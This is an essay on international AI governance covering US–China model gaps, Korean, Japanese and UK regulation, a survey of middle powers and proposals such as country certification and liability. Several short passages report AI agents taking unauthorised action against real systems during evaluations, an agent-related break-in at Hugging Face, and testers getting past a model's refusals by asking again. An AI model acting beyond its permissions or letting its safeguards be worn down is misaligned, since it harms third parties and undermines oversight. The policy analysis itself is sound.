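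CAISI may have an interest in these results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap between the two countries while CAISI's showed a widening one. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek also has an interest, and the benchmarks it selected put its model level with American models that were only two months old.

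UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to favour American companies, although the two work closely together, so its findings provide a partial check on CAISI's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that leading open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

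### Do Chinese models make other countries' rules futile?

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The argument that safety rules are futile because of China depends on three premises:

1. A safety rule slows down the developers it binds or makes their models less attractive.
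2. Chinese developers carry no comparable burden.
3. Chinese models are good enough for users and attackers to switch to them.

If all three are true, a country that regulates its developers loses business to China while the danger remains.

The first premise depends on the rule. A long pause slows a developer down, but a duty to report incidents hardly does.

China regulates AI heavily at home. A Beijing developer must assess its service, file its algorithm, label its output and police political content before it can serve the Chinese market. But these duties give little protection to people abroad, because an attacker anywhere can run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without a filter.

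The measured lag weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. An American rule that delayed each release by 30 days would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month lead. A one-sided pause of a year would use up either lead entirely. Dario Amodei accepts this limit in his call for pacing, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The futility argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against testing or incident reports. It is weakest against rules on weight security, which could preserve the lead by making model weights harder to steal.

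The lead may also depend partly on what American developers release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, holding back an American model would slow its Chinese followers too, and a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. However, the committee is arguing for tougher policy on China, and NDTV reports that others see Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese developers no longer simply copy American systems.

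Even a short lead helps safety, because while only closed models have a dangerous new hacking ability, their developers can monitor users and defenders can fix vulnerable software. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can get that ability despite the safeguards on American models. Rules for American developers can therefore delay this kind of misuse by months but can't prevent it permanently. UK AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two American models made in April 2026.

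Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. People who accept that Chinese models are behind often say China has other advantages, such as talent or electricity. Qian replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and that extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

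The futility argument also doesn't apply to harm a developer causes during its own work. A rule that made OpenAI contain its tests properly could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, whatever models Chinese developers had released.

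## What can countries with few or no frontier developers do?

Most governments have to deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. These governments can still pass laws, ask developers to cooperate voluntarily, offer to test the models, or act jointly with other governments. How much a developer cooperates depends mainly on what it would lose by refusing.

### South Korea's binding law

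South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, lists criteria for these systems, including more than 10²⁶ operations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers must send their results to the science minister, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Korean officials would therefore receive risk assessments that Kenyan officials have no right to see.

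The EU's safety duties for models with systemic risk took effect before Korea's, in August 2025, and apply from a tenth of the computation. *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* in The Korea Herald reports that the Korean government still called its own the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI.

In January the government also believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria, so the safety duty may have applied to nobody when it began. Computation alone probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI and Anthropic already publish frameworks under California's law, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft in which a model had to exceed the threshold and meet further criteria set by the minister. On 3 August legislators proposed letting the state designate high-risk models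 itself, as the European Commission can. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that this was one of nine amendment bills in six weeks.

Another duty clearly does apply to foreign developers. A foreign AI company must appoint a representative in Korea to answer the government's questions if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $670 million);
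- its AI services earned at least 10 billion won;
- it had an average of at least a million users a day in Korea.

OpenAI and Google met South Korea's criteria for having to appoint a domestic agent from the start, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). But by 7 August only Anthropic had completed the filing, according to 이 (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished. People in the industry suggested that the companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the ministry, and that some were waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules. The ministry planned to meet the companies before the end of the year and urge them to file.

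Refusing has cost them little so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly a thousandth of the $20 million capability test in the earlier invented example. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the ministry can fine a company just for failing to appoint a representative, while The Korea Herald says companies are fined only if they ignore a corrective order. Chambers supports Cooley, citing an article of the Act that lists the two as separate grounds for a fine.

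The ministry has put off fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. OpenAI would lose far more from a suspension in Korea than from the fine. But Korean users would lose the service too, so the threat is less believable if the government has no substitute for the service. The government already worries about being cut off. In July, after the United States had restricted access to some models, South Korea's president told officials to prepare on the assumption that access would be blocked, according to 세계일보's *배경훈 "보안 특화 AI모델 연내 출시…미토스급 개발도 검토"*.

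Korea's competition regulator has been firmer under a separate consumer law. In November it told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives by 21 January or risk an immediate investigation (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). These representatives will handle consumer disputes and regulators' inquiries. They may help customers get refunds, but they won't make developers test their models.

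### Japan's soft law

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI but contains no fines. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then give the companies involved guidance or advice. A company that ignores the advice breaks no specific safety rule, though it may attract bad publicity or encourage parliament to pass a stricter law. Japan's existing laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply.

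In an early example, the government asked OpenAI in October 2025 to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from copying Japanese anime and game characters. A minister raised the possibility of using the new Act if OpenAI did not cooperate. OpenAI had promised copyright owners more control some days earlier, so the request may have added little.

Soft law gives developers no reason to keep a model out of Japan, and officials can revise their guidance faster than parliament can amend a statute. However, a careless company can decline to answer the government's questions, so the government may get most of its information from more careful companies.

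Japan has had some influence on other governments. It held the G7 presidency in 2023, when the group began the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as the first multilateral instrument to single out advanced AI systems by their capability.

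### The UK's access by consent

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests models before release, but no statute requires developers to provide them, so it has to offer something in return, mainly skilled testers and access to government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that refuses can still release its model as planned.

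Some developers have given AISI more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, versions of the models that do not refuse requests, and the reasoning of its automated safety monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or enforcing its policies differently. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't list every weakness. The company sells the same products in many countries, so users in countries without frontier developers, such as Kenya, probably got many of the same fixes.

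AISI had much less access at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let it test their newest models before release, although leading companies had backed government testing at a summit in Britain five months earlier. AISI could only keep asking, or test the models once they were public. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Voluntary access can therefore improve without a law, but the companies decide when to grant it.

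The results also go out of date quickly. *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다* (민, 2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. A country that wants its own institute needs secure facilities as well as expert staff.

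South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. According to 민, they will share methods for testing high-risk uses and develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. Sharing methods does not in itself give the institute access to unreleased models. 민 writes that Korea still has to decide how much access outside evaluators should get and when companies must report incidents.

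### A survey of twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues studied how far other governments have gone. They call a jurisdiction a middle power if it has significant influence over how models are used or regulated but no developer based there has trained a model above California's threshold. France qualifies even though Mistral is based there. Their sample contains the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the UK.

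The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification of models, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers left out defence, court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies.

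| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Governing bodies whose mandates are older than general-purpose AI | About four in five |
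| Jurisdictions outside the EU that oblige a model's developer to evaluate it | None |

Korea's duty to assess and reduce risks does not contradict the last row, because the survey treats that area separately from evaluation. Most binding duties apply to businesses that use or buy AI, because existing regulators already supervised those businesses. Prohibitions target what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. A regulator usually can't enforce a ban on a particular use until somebody breaks it.

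The percentages reflect the amount of text more than its legal force, because Schwab and colleagues normally counted each section of a document as one provision. A long set of guidelines can therefore count for more than a short statute. The researchers also used AI models to extract much of the material and chose the sample partly by the languages they could read. These limits matter less for the finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers evaluate their models, since one clear counterexample would refute it.

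Anton Leicht, whose work the survey discusses, argues that middle powers should focus on how people use AI, because their laws cannot constrain American developers. Most of the binding rules in the survey already focus on use. Schwab and colleagues reply that countries can still close some gaps by themselves. For example, almost every evaluation body they found lacks the power to act on its results, and a parliament could grant that power without any foreign government's consent. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the survey.

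### Sharing reports and tests

A small country can ask for a safety report that a developer has already written for a larger market. Under mutual recognition, Korea could accept a developer's Model Report to the EU's AI Office instead of requiring a separate Korean report, and the EU could do the same with Korean reports.

Without such an agreement, people outside Europe may never see the results. The survey cites Christoph (2026), who argues that a provider can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum.

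Some companies favor common rules. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that a policy chief at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wants countries to base their rules on international standards so that compliance work in one market counts in others. This would save AWS money whether or not the standards were strict. A developer could seek approval from the least demanding member first and then use it in all the others, so recognition needs a common minimum and a way to suspend a careless regulator. The AI Office would have to protect trade secrets and security details in any report it shared.

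Governments can also divide up the testing. Members of the international network of AI safety institutes did this in 2025, when they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili and Korean. The testers could download both models' weights, so they did not need special access. To test an unreleased model, they would need the developer's consent or an order from a government with power over the developer.

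Developers are starting to pay for more outside testing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture plan to spend at least $1 billion each on independent evaluation over five years, and to give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. But 민 points out that companies still choose the evaluators and decide what to publish. A group of countries that paid for its own evaluators could at least decide for itself what to publish.

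### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes putting trade pressure on developers' home countries. A new international body would certify countries, rather than companies or models, based on whether they supervise their developers properly. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also ban exports of specialised chips to those states. A state might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

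Import bans of this kind could influence practices that host countries cannot inspect, because the home country would have to supervise training, the security of model weights and internal tests to keep its developers' export markets. Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from civil aviation and from the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering. Governments have a strong reason to stay off the task force's blacklist because banks treat business with listed countries as risky.

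The home country gains from certification if its developers' profits in the certified markets exceed the cost of meeting the standard. The importing countries have a harder choice, because a ban hurts their own businesses if the home country refuses to comply. Suppose ten importing countries would each gain safety benefits worth $5 billion a year if the home country accepted the standard, and would each lose $3 billion a year if they had to ban its models. These figures and the probabilities in the table are invented.

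| Who would enforce the ban? | Chance that the home country accepts | Expected benefit for one country | Expected loss from the ban | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One country alone | 2% | $0.1 billion | $2.94 billion | −$2.84 billion |
| All ten | 60% | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| The other nine, while this country admits everything | 55% | $2.75 billion | $0 | $2.75 billion |

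All ten countries do better with the scheme than without it. But each would gain another $0.95 billion by leaving while the others stayed, and if all of them reasoned this way, the scheme would collapse. The ban on goods that contain uncertified AI is meant to prevent this. If Korea left and its carmakers used an uncertified American model in their cars, they could no longer sell those cars in the other nine countries. Korea would stay if it expected to lose more than $0.95 billion a year in such sales.

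The members would also have to detect cheating. An inspector can more easily check whether a car contains a banned battery than whether an engineer used a banned model to design the brakes. A country could also pass good laws to win its certificate and then rarely enforce them. Open weights make an import ban even harder to enforce.

The United States also helped to enforce the aviation and banking schemes, but for frontier AI it is one of the two countries that most need to comply. It could respond to a ban with tariffs, which would raise the $3 billion loss, or pre-empt one by cutting off its allies' access to the models. The importing countries have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and Korean companies supply much of the memory, so banning these exports could slow training. But these countries also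 depend on American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, so they have strong reasons not to try it.

Smaller developers might also object. An industry source in 세계일보's *'AI 감속'에 복잡해진 한국 셈법… 기회냐 새 장벽이냐* feared that permanent evaluation and similar duties would shut out Korean companies, which already have less money, talent and computing power. A threshold like California's would exempt most of these companies.

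### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an international "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). He based the idea on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new body would evaluate AI models before release and that he had discussed it with the other G7 countries (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

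In a joint statement at the United Nations on 22 September, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

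The Financial Stability Board cannot fine banks, so it relies on its members, which include the countries with the largest banks, to carry out its recommendations through their own laws. A technology board without the United States could agree on tests and share warnings, but it would have to ask developers for unreleased models, as AISI does. If the United States joined and Congress passed a law requiring developers to provide them, the board could rely on that law instead.

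A frightening incident might make governments more willing to coordinate, but the break-in at Hugging Face has not been enough so far. Chatham House researchers cited in the survey argue that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if it builds on existing institutions. In November, several groups asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a global safety board, according to Uuk. On 3 December, Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether it was certain to go ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

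### Liability and public procurement

A country could let victims sue developers rather than require specific tests. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains why suing across borders is difficult. A victim must find a court with jurisdiction, establish which country's law applies, and show which company in a long supply chain was at fault.

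In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives a patient false information. The patient can probably sue the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Even if the patient wins against the developer, the patient may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

These obstacles reduce developers' incentive to be careful. Suppose a $20 million test would prevent $50 million of harm in Kenya, and victims have a 5% chance of winning and collecting full damages. Without the test, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages, so it saves money by skipping the test. If the victims' chance were 50%, it would expect to pay $25 million, and running the test would save it money.

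A host country can raise that chance by making someone within its borders responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim from an importer or authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the Union. The directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

Tran also looks at pooled compensation, as used for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. A fund could pay victims quickly without first deciding which company was to blame. It would encourage safety only if careless developers had to pay more into it. No fund or lawsuit can reverse a catastrophe or collect more in damages than the responsible companies can pay.

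Public procurement avoids some of these problems because the government is a customer. Kenya's health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplied its test results, tested the model in Swahili and promised to report incidents within 72 hours. A ministry with $5 million to spend could not expect the developer to run a new $20 million test, but it could reasonably ask for an existing report. Several governments buying together could ask for more.

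Private buyers could set similar conditions. Choi Jeong-ju, who heads AI research at the Korean company Konan Technology, said that Korean firms could compete on verification if buyers of frontier models required independent checks, according to a Yonhap news agency report in 세계일보. He warned that Korea might otherwise have to buy other countries' results.

Contract terms usually protect only the buyer and its users. A ministry can demand a safe chatbot for its hospitals, but the contract won't stop a criminal from using the same model through another account.

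### Which practices need the home country?

A host country has the most control over what happens within its borders and after a model's release. The earlier a practice occurs in a model's development, the more the host country must rely on the developer's consent or the developer's home government to influence it.

| Safety practice | What a host country can do by itself | What it needs others for |
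|---|---|---|
| Filters, labels and monitoring | Require them for local users | Control of open weights, which even the home country loses after release |
| Incident reports | Require them by law or contract | Checking what happened inside the developer |
| Capability tests | Test models that are on sale or open to download | Access before release, unless its market is large enough to insist |
| Release | Close its own market | Stopping a release elsewhere |
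| Weight security | Ask for evidence or an outside audit | Inspecting the developer's offices and data centres |
| Containment of internal tests | Prosecute if agents attack computers on its territory | Supervising the tests before anything escapes |

Incident reports are probably the easiest place for most countries to start, since a report takes a developer little effort and officials can act on it locally. Developers may report late unless they have a duty to report by a set deadline. OpenAI told the Australian government about an incident involving its agents roughly three months after it happened, according to 민. Australia could have required an earlier report by law, but only officials with access to OpenAI's tests could have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else's computers.
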